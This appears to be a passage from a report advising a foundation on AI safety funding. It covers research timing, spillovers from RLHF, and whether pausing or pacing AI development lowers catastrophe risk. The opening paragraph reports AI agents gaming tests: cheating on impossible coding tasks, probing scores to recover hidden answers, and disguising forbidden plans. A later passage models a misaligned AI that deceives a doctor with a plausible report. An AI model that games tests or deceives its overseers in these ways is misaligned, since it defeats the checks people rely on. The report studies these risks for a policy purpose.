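Researchers already have plenty of evidence that agents take shortcuts. The paper notes that when a coding task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. Wen's agents worked out some of the hidden answers by changing one response at a time and watching the score, which none of the researchers had predicted. Chen's team caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted the same method to try for a lucky score, but a few disguised forbidden plans. These tricks were fairly easy to find because the tasks had clear scores.

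In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) consider the worse case of an AI that may be trying to do harm. In their model, a doctor asks an AI which patients need a treatment. The doctor knows that 40% of patients need it. Treating someone who needs it is worth 1, and treating someone who does not is worth −1. The AI sees an attribute that splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%. At best, an aligned AI picks out exactly the right 40%, for an average of 0.4 per patient. At worst, a misaligned AI gives a report that fits everything the doctor knows but persuades the doctor to treat the other 60%, for an average of −0.6. If those are the two possibilities, following the AI is better than treating nobody only when the chance that it is aligned is above 60%.

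The doctor guards against bad advice by limiting how many patients it can affect. If 25% of patients need treatment and the AI can single out only 1%, its advice can cause at most 1% to be treated wrongly. A funder could do the same in research by letting agents choose and run thousands of experiments, while people repeat the few that a model's release depends on. This is somewhat slower, and it works only while people can still understand the experiments.

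### Sorting projects by start date

An adviser can sort most proposals with two estimates and a few rules.

1. Estimate when the project would finish if it began now. Include stages that no tool can shorten, such as growing cells or waiting for a developer's next training run.
2. Estimate when it would finish if it began a year from now with better tools.
3. If the later start would finish first, wait. Whenever the slower version would have been ready in time, the faster one will be too, and it will probably cost less.
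4. If the earlier start would finish first, compare the money saved by waiting with the chance that the deadline falls between the two dates. Give early deadlines extra weight, because the field will have done less work by then.
5. Split any project whose parts give different answers.

Here are the rules applied to some projects, with invented times.

| Project | Ready if begun now | Ready if begun in a year | Advice |
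|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a safety bound that researchers have already stated | 36 months | 18 months | Wait |
| Decide which bounds would matter for a real model | 12 months | 22 months | Start now |
| Repeat the laboratory trial of AI help for biology novices | 10 months | 22 months | Start now |
| Build monitoring into a developer's systems | 24 months | 30 months | Start now |
| Fix a failure that benchmarks already measure | 1 month | 13 months | Start now, using agents |
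| Train specialists in a new field | 48 months | 60 months | Start now if the benefit is large enough |

The monitoring project is the hardest to decide on. If waiting six months cut its cost by a quarter, and the chance of a deadline in that time were only 5%, waiting would be the better choice on cost alone. But Barak's argument is a stronger reason to start now, because later discoveries about monitoring will be of little use to a developer that has no system in which to use them. The laboratory trial is also worth starting now because its result could change how the foundation divides the rest of its money, which is Ord's reason for doing course-setting work early.

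The team that hopes to prove limits on an AI system's behaviour appears in the first two rows. The foundation could give it $1 million now to work out which limits matter and test them on small models, and reserve the other $4 million for AI agents to attempt the proofs and for people to check that the assumptions hold. Companies don't share their strongest models, so the foundation should arrange access to a suitable one before it decides to postpone the proofs.

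## Checking whether safety work also speeds up the danger

A grant for safety work can also bring the deadline closer, for example if engineers use the interpretability team's tools to make models more capable. So far the adviser has assumed that the deadline depends only on other people's work. The adviser also has to consider whether the protection a project adds is worth the lost time.

### Bringing protective technology forward

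Differential technology development is the principle of speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that increase it. Bostrom proposed it in *Existential Risks* (2002) because he expected bans to be broken. In a world of many independent countries, somebody will probably develop any technology that is feasible and profitable, and a single breach could be fatal if the technology is something like a self-replicating machine. But people can influence the order in which technologies arrive. In biotechnology, Bostrom wanted to promote vaccines, sensors and protective gear, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

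In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues developed the idea for governments and funders and distinguished three kinds of protective technology. The older examples below come from a book chapter by their co-author Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*.

| Kind | How it lowers the risk | Older example | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Changes the risky technology itself | Coded locks on nuclear weapons | Training a model on the reasons for behaving well |
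| Defensive | Limits the harm without changing the technology | Seat belts and airbags | Screening orders for synthetic DNA |
| Substitute | Does the same job with less risk | Clean energy in place of fossil fuels | A narrow tool in place of a general agent |

The principle is useful only if people can foresee what a technology will do and can change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. According to Sandberg, foresight is easiest when the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology, as it did with nuclear weapons, or when the technology improves in small steps. Foresight can also fail badly. In the 1960s, Soviet military censors saw no use for Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, so they let him publish it. American engineers then drew on it for their stealth bomber.

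The timing of progress is easiest to change in a neglected field that already has a working core technology. The price of solar panels fell by about 20% each time total shipments doubled, so early support made solar power cheap sooner. AI safety is a small field, so funding can probably speed it up. Predicting how the results will be used is harder, because a better understanding of AI models is useful for almost anything.

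Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, objects that well-informed people often disagree about which technologies are protective. For example, a country with a missile shield, which sounds defensive, can strike first with less fear of retaliation. Opinions also change. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies to promote, because it would help against other dangers such as nanotechnology, and Nielsen suspects that few people would now agree. He recommends regular reassessment by independent people with different views. For a funder, this means estimating each project's effects and giving little weight to the label "safety research".

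Funders also decide separately, which makes it easier to speed a project up than to hold it back. A good project needs only one funder to see its value, but a harmful one needs only one funder to make a mistake. If ten funders each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a harmful project to be safe, the chance that at least one of them pays for it is

1 − 0.9^10 = 0.65

or 65%. Sandberg recommends better coordination, or at least pooling information, so a funder that turns a project down because of its side effects should tell the others why.

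### How safety research can backfire

Safety work speeds up the danger most directly when a result improves capabilities, as in the interpretability example. The before-and-after test of general ability used to guard against safetywashing can also detect such an improvement. Once it is published, any developer can use it, including careless ones.

Safety research can also remove an obstacle to deployment. Suppose a company is holding back an AI agent because it sometimes deletes customers' files. A monitor that catches the deletions would let the company sell the agent to thousands of firms, even if the monitor misses rarer and worse failures. The agent would be no more capable than before, but people would start relying on it sooner, and the sales would help pay for the next model.

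Finally, safety research can give people false reassurance. This could have happened when Anthropic trained on scenarios like its own tests, if the company had looked only at the test results. False reassurance can do harm even if it doesn't make the danger arrive sooner, because people take risks they would otherwise have avoided.

### The net-effect test

These effects can go into one sum:

net benefit = risk removed − (months the deadline comes forward × value of a month) − risk added by false reassurance

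Suppose a large project would cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points but bring the deadline forward by 0.2 months, or about six days. Another month of preparation would have cut the chance by 2 points. If the project gives nobody false reassurance, the net benefit is

0.5 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.1

or 0.1 points, so the side effect cancels four fifths of the benefit. Small changes in the inputs turn the answer negative.

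| Risk removed (points) | Months forward | Value of a month (points) | Net benefit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2 | +0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 2 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 3 | −0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 2 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | +0.3 |

The net benefit reaches zero when the deadline moves by 0.25 months, or between seven and eight days. Nobody can estimate a spillover to within two days, so an adviser should treat it as unclear whether this project does more good than harm, and look for a way to change the project.

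For an ordinary grant, the adviser can do a similar check without putting a value on a month. If the field keeps growing at its present rate, it will do about 107 researcher-years of work a month in 2029. The foundation's grant buys 20 in total. If every researcher-year is equally useful, the grant does no good overall if it brings a deadline at the end of 2029 forward by 20/107 of a month (just under six days) or more.

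To do that within three years, the project would have to speed up AI progress by about 0.5% for the whole period. Very few grants of this size would have that much effect, but occasionally every developer adopts a result. Suppose the interpretability team has a 5% chance of a discovery that speeds up progress by 2% for three years. That discovery would bring the deadline forward by 22 days, so the expected loss is about one day, or a fifth of the grant's value, which the foundation could accept.

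The adviser should count only effects that would not have happened anyway. Developers work hard to make their models more capable, so they might soon have found the same improvement themselves. They have less reason to look for the safety benefit. If there is a 50% chance that they would have found the improvement just as early, the expected shift in the first example drops from 0.2 to 0.1 months and the net benefit rises to 0.3 points.

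An estimate of the value of an extra month before advanced AI should also account for other disasters that could happen in that time. *Differential technological development*, an early analysis, used a simple model in which faster progress towards advanced AI could easily lower the total risk of extreme catastrophes, but the result depended heavily on quantities that are very hard to estimate. Extra time now looks more valuable than it would in such a model, because very capable systems already exist and researchers still can't reliably align them.

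### The dispute over human feedback

The best-known argument about spillovers concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training a model to give answers that people like. People rate or compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their judgements. Developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Paul Christiano helped develop the technique at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 as a step towards supervising AI systems whose work is too hard for people to judge. OpenAI later used it for ChatGPT, which had about 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its launch.

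That month Christiano defended RLHF research in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He argued that researchers learn little about harder alignment problems until they have tried the basic solution. Some more ambitious plans, such as having AI systems debate each other to help a human judge, also build directly on RLHF. He thought the research had done little to speed up AI progress, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and other people would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially. He roughly guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years. Over four years, 0.3% is about four days.

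Christiano also doubted that holding the technique back would have gained much time. He expected that people would have underestimated AI for longer, then invested more suddenly when they noticed their mistake, which would have cancelled most of the delay.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, an older model that had attracted much less attention. He estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI. Christiano answered that the free, simple chat interface mattered more, and the public would soon have discovered how good language models had become anyway.

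When Habryka and Christiano compared figures, they disagreed less than it had seemed. Habryka put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of only 2% to 5%. Christiano thought that releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka thought it was 8 to 16 weeks and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF.

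If losing a month adds 2 points of risk, as in the example above, losing four to eight weeks would add between 1.8 and 3.7 points. Christiano's guess of four days would add about 0.3, though it covered only his own work. RLHF research was worth doing only if it removed at least as much risk as it added.

Christiano would also consider the lost time less valuable. If ChatGPT arrived early, so did the public concern and safety research that followed it. The field then lost a week in the late 2010s, when few people worked on safety, and kept the busier weeks just before the deadline. This is a good argument for safety work that grows in response to AI progress, but a weaker one for work that moves at its own pace, such as training specialists or passing laws, because an earlier deadline leaves less time to finish it.

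Microsoft's Bing chatbot, released in February 2023, provided some inconclusive evidence about whether developers needed RLHF. Outside observers guessed that Microsoft had trained it on example conversations and had not used RLHF, and it could be strikingly hostile to users. Habryka concluded that the alternatives to RLHF were not good enough for a commercial product. Others thought Microsoft had simply trained the chatbot badly.

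Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, makes the broader criticism that practical alignment work speeds up AI by making it more acceptable to governments and more attractive to investors. He argues that Christiano only partly faces up to this. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, adds that the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would give people, including the power to create other dangerous technologies. If he is right, even perfectly aligned AI would leave much of the danger in place, so alignment research has less benefit to weigh against the harm of speeding up AI.

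Christiano's guess about the spillover was probably too low, given how strongly companies and investors reacted to ChatGPT. His argument about learning from basic solutions has held up better. Researchers have studied models trained by rewarding good answers and learned a lot about how that training goes wrong. Nobody can show how much of that they would have learned without RLHF, or how much later ChatGPT would have succeeded.

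### Solving problems that leaders already understand

Safety research can also speed up the danger without making any model more capable. In November 2025 Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI risk, made this argument in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*.

A safety problem is legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it, and so are unlikely to let anyone release an AI system while the problem appears unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure or easy to overlook, so they may well allow the release anyway. Solving a legible problem removes a reason to wait, so the release happens sooner and researchers have less time to work on the illegible problems. Wei Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value. Making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders would then wait for a solution.

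One of Wei Dai's examples of a legible problem is a model that helps terrorists build biological weapons on request. Illegible problems are harder to illustrate, since most readers would not recognise them as real. Wei Dai's candidates include philosophical problems, such as how to direct a powerful AI when people's moral views may be badly mistaken.

Several readers replied that unsolved problems do not stop deployment. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, called itself "MechaHitler", and about a week later the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. Developers had also failed to adopt known remedies for some of the incidents in the Singapore Consensus because of market pressure. But Anthropic's delay in pretraining its next model shows that known problems can hold a developer back. Wei Dai answered that the argument can be restricted to problems that do delay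 deployment.

The net-effect test shows how much depends on this. Let w be the chance that leaders would wait for a solution. If they would wait, somebody would have solved the problem before release anyway, so the project removes no risk and only brings the release forward. If they wouldn't wait, the project removes risk and leaves the date unchanged. With the earlier figures, the net benefit is

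(1 − w) × 0.5 − w × 0.2 × 2

which is +0.41 points when w is 10% and −0.31 when it is 90%. It reaches zero at 56%, so Wei Dai's conclusion holds on these figures only if leaders are more likely than not to wait.

The threshold is much lower if the project would remove the last obstacle to a release. Suppose it would solve the problem six months sooner than anyone else would. Those months are worth 12 points, and the project does harm overall if there is more than a 4% chance that leaders would have waited. An adviser should therefore ask developers which problems are holding up a release now and how soon they expect to solve them without the project.

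The other main reply is that people may have to solve easier problems first. In a version Wei Dai attributes to Christiano, researchers may need to align current models before they can learn to supervise much stronger ones. Some commenters added that legible problems are easier to make progress on, because researchers can demonstrate them in real models and test solutions. Others pointed out that legibility comes in degrees, so trying to solve a half-understood problem can help leaders understand it.

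If the project also removes 0.3 points of risk by helping researchers with a harder problem, and does so whether or not leaders wait, the break-even value of w rises from 56% to 89%. But nearly any applicant can say that their work will help with something harder, so the adviser should ask them to name the problem and describe the next experiment that a success would make possible. Wei Dai, responding to Christiano, asks whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

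### What this changes for the foundation

Wei Dai's argument hardly counts against the biology team, even though the team works on one of the most legible problems. Most developers aren't waiting for the team's filter because they don't want it, so finishing it would not make them release any sooner.

The team that trains models on reasons for good behaviour is more likely to speed up the danger. Companies want agents that they can leave unsupervised, and some may be delaying products until they have them. The foundation could ask the team to spend part of its grant on demonstrating failures that its training does not fix. Developers who saw those failures would have a reason to wait, which could offset some of the speed-up from the training. The team should also agree to reconsider its direction if company leaders come to understand the problem and start delaying releases because of it,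 since further work on a solution could then do more harm than good.

Too much concern about spillovers also harms safety work. One reader of Wei Dai's essay argued that fear of advancing capabilities has done more to stop good alignment ideas than to slow AI. Christiano warned that safety researchers who avoid everything useful will lack the engineering skill to put their own methods into practice. The foundation can limit this harm by applying the full test only to projects that developers would want for commercial reasons. The team that hopes to prove limits on AI behaviour probably needs only a short check, unless its proofs would allow a company to release something it is now holding back.

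## Deciding whether to slow AI development so that safety research can catch up

So far the deadline has depended on how fast other people build AI, but companies and governments can also delay it on purpose. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, separates three things people need to develop advanced AI safely: progress on safety, the ability to evaluate risk, and the ability to hold development back when necessary. The foundation can't slow development itself, but a government or a company may ask its adviser whether the benefits of delay outweigh the drawbacks.

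### State risk and step risk

State risk is the danger of having a model of a given ability in use. It builds up over time because each month gives the model more chances to do harm. Step risk is the danger of advancing to a stronger model, whose behaviour nobody yet knows. It depends on how far developers advance, not on how long they take.

Waiting to build a more advanced AI model reduces the total risk only if safety research makes building it safer in the meantime. Suppose that using today's model carries a risk of 0.2% a month, and that building its successor carries a one-off risk of 10%. If a company builds the successor after six months, the total risk is about 1.2 + 10 = 11.2%. If it waits 12 months and safety research achieves nothing, the total is slightly higher, at 2.4 + 10 = 12.4%. If the extra research halves the risk from building the successor, the total falls to 2.4 + 5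 = 7.4%.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan applies this to a particularly dangerous stretch of development, from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In his scenario, this stretch takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI. If the hazard over the whole stretch adds up to H, the probability of losing control is 1 − e^(−H), so 75% corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386.

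Gan measures safety knowledge on a logarithmic scale, on which 0.69 units halve every later hazard. A month of research at the usual level of effort adds 0.0861 units. If development stops for a month at the start and then continues as it would have, the hazard saved is about

0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.0024 = 0.117

The first term is the knowledge gained multiplied by the hazard still ahead. The second is the state risk of using the present model for another month. The saving would lower the 75% by about three percentage points. The first models in Gan's scenario carry so little state risk that an extra month early on would break even if safety research were only 2% as productive as he assumes.

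Three quarters of the danger falls in the last three of the 18 months. A pause after about month 16, with the usual level of safety effort, raises the total risk because the model in use is already very dangerous and little of the hazard is left for research to reduce. Slowing development steadily can also raise the risk. If safety research achieves nothing, limits on computing power that stretch the 18 months to 30 raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend longer with every model, including the dangerous ones.

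### A cap on danger and a limit on delay

A regulator may want to promise both to keep risk below a monthly cap and to keep development from falling too far behind a rival's. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives the example of a cap of 1% existential risk per company per month. Gan uses about 1.6% for each of three companies, or a total hazard of 0.0492 a month. He also limits the delay to any stage of development to 12 months, because the AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Development that would take 18 months without delay can therefore last at most 30 months.

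Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, at which rate a catastrophe would come after about 11 days on average. That is 57 times the cap. The knowledge needed to bring it down is

ln(2.82 / 0.0492) = 4.05 units

Devoting all of a company's computing power to safety would multiply the usual 5% share by 20, but Gan assumes diminishing returns, so learning would be only 2.7 times as fast, at 0.236 units a month. The shortest possible time is

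4.05 / 0.236 = 17.2 months

which fits within the 30 allowed. But if safety research were only half as productive as in the scenario, the minimum would be 34 months. The two promises become incompatible when productivity falls below 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the value Gan fitted. The order in which the company works makes no difference to this limit.

| Productivity, compared with the fitted value | Least time needed | Can a regulator keep both promises? |
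|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 months | Yes |
| 0.69 | 25 months | Yes, just |
| 0.6 | 29 months | Unknown |
| 0.5 | 34 months | No |

The answer is unknown between 0.57 and 0.69 because the minimum time leaves no computing power for building the models. Gan describes a policy that keeps both promises from 0.69 upwards, which proves that it is possible.

Under this policy, the company first uses all its computing power for safety research for a year, during which its computing power quadruples. It can then repeat the original 18 months of development using 12.5% of its computing power, instead of the 50% it would have needed a year earlier, and put the rest into safety. At a productivity of 0.69, this leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed in the fitted scenario.

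Customers would lose 13% of the value of five years of service, including all of the value from the first two years. If the regulator could rule out safety productivity below the fitted value, the version of the policy with the smallest loss would need only seven and a half months of learning, and customers would lose 4.1%. That version would also leave an 8% risk, so better evidence about safety productivity would reduce what customers lose for the same level of risk.

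The policy has two weak points. Gan assumes that computing power keeps growing at the same rate, but a company that served no customers for 30 months would struggle to pay for that growth. The policy also relies on early research still working on much stronger models. If half of the early knowledge no longer worked by the end, the policy could achieve both promised results only if the productivity of safety research were higher than the fitted value.

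### Who gives up the computing power

Most companies would reject two years without customers, so a regulator might ask for less. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) supposes that a company gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety. Any extra computing power for safety has to come from capability research or customers.

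Suppose customers bear the loss, and the regulator limits it to 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. A rule that keeps the share of computing power used for safety constant could then raise that share from 5% to 14.8%, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Starting the share above a third and reducing it over time lowers the chance to 51%, with the same loss to customers. The declining share does better because early research helps protect against nearly all the danger, and customers lose less early in the period, when the models are weaker.

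If the computing power for safety research comes from capability research instead, customers keep their present share but wait longer for better models and for the computing power that becomes free when development ends. Taking computing power from customers is therefore better if they would have more than 63.5% of the total once development ended. Otherwise the company should slow capability research as well.

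The answer also depends on the share of computing power that capability research already takes. If that share is above about 64%, slowing capability research is the cheaper choice, however much computing power customers could use later. According to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73% of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, which suggests that it should slow capability research. But that figure includes serving free users and the company's own use of its models, so the share for research could be below 64%.

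A regulator would have to set these shares before knowing how well safety research works. Gan considers 13 possibilities and chooses a fixed rule by minimax regret. In the ten possibilities where safety work doesn't advance capability, much the same rule is best, and the chosen rule is never more than 0.28 points of risk worse than the best constant rule he tested for that possibility. The regulator knows in advance how long each rule will delay development and what it will cost customers.

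This changes if safety research also speeds up AI, because a rule requiring it then delays development less and burdens customers less than expected. A regulator who knew this would require more safety research. A regulator who doesn't know loses up to 5.9 points when customers can use all the computing power that capability research releases. Before choosing the shares, the regulator therefore has more reason to find out whether safety research speeds up AI than to determine exactly how productive it is.

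### How much depends on the starting estimates

The inputs to both papers are judgments rather than measurements. The AI Futures Project supplied the figures of 18 months and 75%, and estimated that a good system of risk caps could cut the risk to 40%. It offered these figures as an example and said it was highly uncertain about how fast AI would improve and how hard alignment would be. Gan set safety productivity by assuming that the fall from 75% to 40% came from a 12-month pause, which is his own reading of the estimate.

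Other estimates are much lower. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5% to 10%. Gan lowers the cap in proportion to the risk, so the figure stays at 17.2 months. If the regulator instead kept the cap at 0.0492, the cap would be much easier to meet from a lower starting risk.

| Risk at full speed | Risk if customers fund early safety research | Least time to meet the original cap |
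|---|---|---|
| 75% | 51% | 17 months |
| 25% | 14% | 10 months |
| 10% | 5% | 6 months |
| 5% | 3% | 3 months |

Early safety research removes between a third and a half of the risk in every row, so the case for it does not depend on accepting the 75% figure, while the case for a long delay relies more on that figure.

### Stopping until safety research is ready

MIRI thinks safety research progresses too slowly for any short delay to be enough. After doing technical alignment research for most of its history, it announced in early 2024 that such research was very unlikely to be ready in time, and turned mainly to policy and public communication. It now favours building the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI worldwide, which it calls an Off Switch, followed by an internationally coordinated halt.

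In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, who runs it, called for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it, and research into better algorithms. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that their proposed treaty has no end date, although they seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

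If safety productivity may be close to zero, Gan's arithmetic supports part of this position. No regulator could then keep any strict cap by a fixed date, so the date would have to be dropped. But stopping does not remove state risk. At the start of Gan's scenario, this risk is 0.0024 a month. Over ten years, that gives a 25% chance of catastrophe if safety research achieves nothing, and about 3% at the fitted productivity. A halt would therefore be much safer if it began before models reached the level at which the scenario starts, or if people also stopped using the most dangerous ones.

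MIRI's pessimism about research is hard to refute because nobody has tested a safety method on a superintelligent system. The mixed results so far are reason to doubt that a year or two will be enough, but they don't justify concluding that research cannot succeed.

### What delay costs the people alive now

Bostrom counts the people who would die during a delay, whom Gan leaves out. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of the diseases that kill them. Bostrom compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. If people today have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 with superintelligence, launching it immediately would raise their life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

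That compares launching now with never launching. If safety improves in the meantime, waiting can be better than either. Let p be the chance that an immediate launch kills everyone, r the rate at which research lowers it, and m and n the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The delay that maximises life expectancy is

ln(p × (m + r) / (m − n)) / r

or zero if that is negative. With p at 50% and research halving the risk each year, r is 0.693, m is 1/40 and n is 1/1,400. The best delay is ln(14.8)/0.693, or 3.9 years. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these results for other cases:

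| Yearly fall in risk from research | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The optimal delay is longest when safety research makes slow but real progress. Fast research soon makes the launch safe enough, and if research makes no progress, people die during a delay that doesn't make the launch any safer. Bostrom deliberately counts only people alive now, so MIRI could accept all his calculations and still disagree. Someone who also cares about future generations would put far more weight on avoiding extinction, and Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays can then be worthwhile if they lower the risk. An adviser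 should find out which view a funder holds before using the table.

### Whether to pause early or late

Bostrom would put most of the delay near the end of development, once a very powerful system exists, because researchers can then test it directly under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their own work. He expects rapid progress over the first weeks or months, then diminishing returns. He advises moving quickly towards the capability and then pausing briefly before deploying it widely, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In its August proposal, the AI Futures Project also put the most value on slowing down late, because smarter AI systems could help more with alignment.

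In Gan's basic scenario, pausing at the start is better than pausing later because what researchers learn protects against everything that follows. An immediate 12-month pause that puts the freed computing power into safety research lowers the risk from 75% to 15%. If stronger models make research three times as productive and half of the early knowledge stops working, the best time to start moves to about month 9. Even then, the risk is 27% with a late pause and 30% with an early one, so mistiming the pause adds three percentage points of risk, compared with about 45 for not pausing at all.

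Waiting also assumes that people will be able to stop when they need to. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than expected. Part of the danger may come before any deployment, from the company's own use of the model. Pausing early is safer unless a company can show that it will be able to stop later.

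### Proposals for pacing AI

In this debate, "pacing" means deliberately controlling how fast AI improves. In November 2026 Amodei called a pause infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and measures to pace the most advanced models. Under the speed limit, companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help develop the next one.

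In a passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project disagreed. Lifland reports their estimates of how much time this delay and other measures would gain, and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates how much time would be gained by capping the computing power used for capability research.

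| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait, which Anthropic is trying | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks |
| 60–90 day wait for all companies | Full automation of AI research | 2 months |
| The same wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 | Rapid AI self-improvement | 1 year |

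The six-week delay gains only two or three days because other research at the company continues, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. At Gan's rate of three points a month, two or three days are worth about a quarter of a point, compared with about four points for six weeks without any development. But the delay also gives Anthropic time to improve the security and alignment of its next model, which these estimates don't include. Amodei and the forecasters can both be right, because a company can lose its place in the race by waiting six weeks even if the wait hardly changes when the capability arrives.

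Lifland thinks AI development needs to slow down for many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if China were determined to race, and then as slowly as possible. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040.

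In August the group described four measures that the US government could adopt one after another: a temporary pause, minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, a rule that only models at least nine months old may assist AI research, and a cap on risk. Gan tested a version of each, set to use a year of delay, under ten assumptions about how safety research works. In his version of the pause, the freed computing power went to safety research.

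| Measure | Least favourable assumption | Most favourable assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Pause with more safety research | Risk falls 21 points | Risk falls 68 points |
| Minimum shares | Risk falls 15 points | Risk falls 71 points |
| Only older models may assist AI research | Risk rises 12 points | Risk falls 36 points |
| Cap on risk | Risk rises 24 points | Risk falls 74 points |

The first two measures lowered the risk every time because they increase safety research early. The risk cap can lower the risk the most, but it slows development late, when the models in use are most dangerous.

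A cap also requires someone to measure the risk. Westover argues that nobody currently knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so assessors would have to rely on disputed judgments while under pressure to approve the model. Computing power is much easier to check, so until risk assessment improves, requiring a minimum share of it for safety research is a better first rule than a risk cap.

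### Losing a lead, and losing control of the rules

The main objection to slowing down is that rivals may keep going. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt progress and then resume from a worse position. He is more open to pacing but complains that nobody has said clearly what it means in practice. The AI Futures Project puts the leading country's advantage at only four to eight months, and open-weight models trail the best models by about four months, so a long delay by one country could use up its lead.

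When the leading AI developer slows down, its followers also slow somewhat, because they have less capable models to copy and fewer advances to steal. A short pause by the leader also ends naturally when a competitor catches up. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive, because it needs no new regulator and is unlikely to become permanent.

He thinks government and international bans could go wrong in more ways. Development could move to less careful countries or into secret military projects. Better chips and algorithms could accumulate during a ban and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends. Enforcement could require oppressive surveillance, and a temporary ban could become permanent. A pause that came too early could discredit later calls for one.

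KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, replies that regulating AI too little would be far worse than regulating it too much, and that a society that wanted the benefits of AI would probably not forget to restart development. She compares people who fear a permanent halt to someone on fire who refuses to be put out in case they never get warm again. The reply is persuasive about the relative size of the harms, but does less to answer the worry that development would continue elsewhere.

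Regulatory capture, where an industry gains control of the rules it must follow, is another concern. Westover expects companies could continue dangerous work with official approval. Other critics fear that leading companies would write rules only they could afford to follow. A government could reduce both problems by paying the assessors itself and applying the rules only to the largest developers. Limits on computing power are also harder for a government to misuse against a company it dislikes, because they apply equally to every leading company.

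An adviser can find useful work without settling this dispute. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States keep its lead in AI while using its talks with China to agree on guidelines and prepare ways of checking compliance. A government would need such checks for a pause of any length or a cap on computing power. The foundation could fund research on them. It could also fund experiments that measure how much each safety method reduces misbehaviour as models get stronger. The results would help a regulator estimate how much delay is enough.

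## Preparing for dangerous capabilities that spread before safe methods exist

A slowdown may never happen, or it may end before safety research catches up. The adviser then has to plan for a case in which anyone can download a model that can break into a power company's computers, and no method makes every copy safe.

### Which research keeps its value

A method against misuse that works only if every developer adopts it loses most of its value once dangerous capabilities spread, because a malicious user can go to a developer that hasn't adopted it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 29 organisations had already trained models using more computing power than GPT-3, so even a popular method would probably miss a few developers. Some refuse on principle. The French company Mistral, for example, released some models without safeguards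 so that users could test and refine their own. Others lose control of their models, as Meta did when Llama leaked online a week after the company began giving researchers access on request.

The biology team's filter would still help, but mainly by delaying attackers. If the best open-weight developers used it, attackers would have to wait for a less careful developer to catch up.

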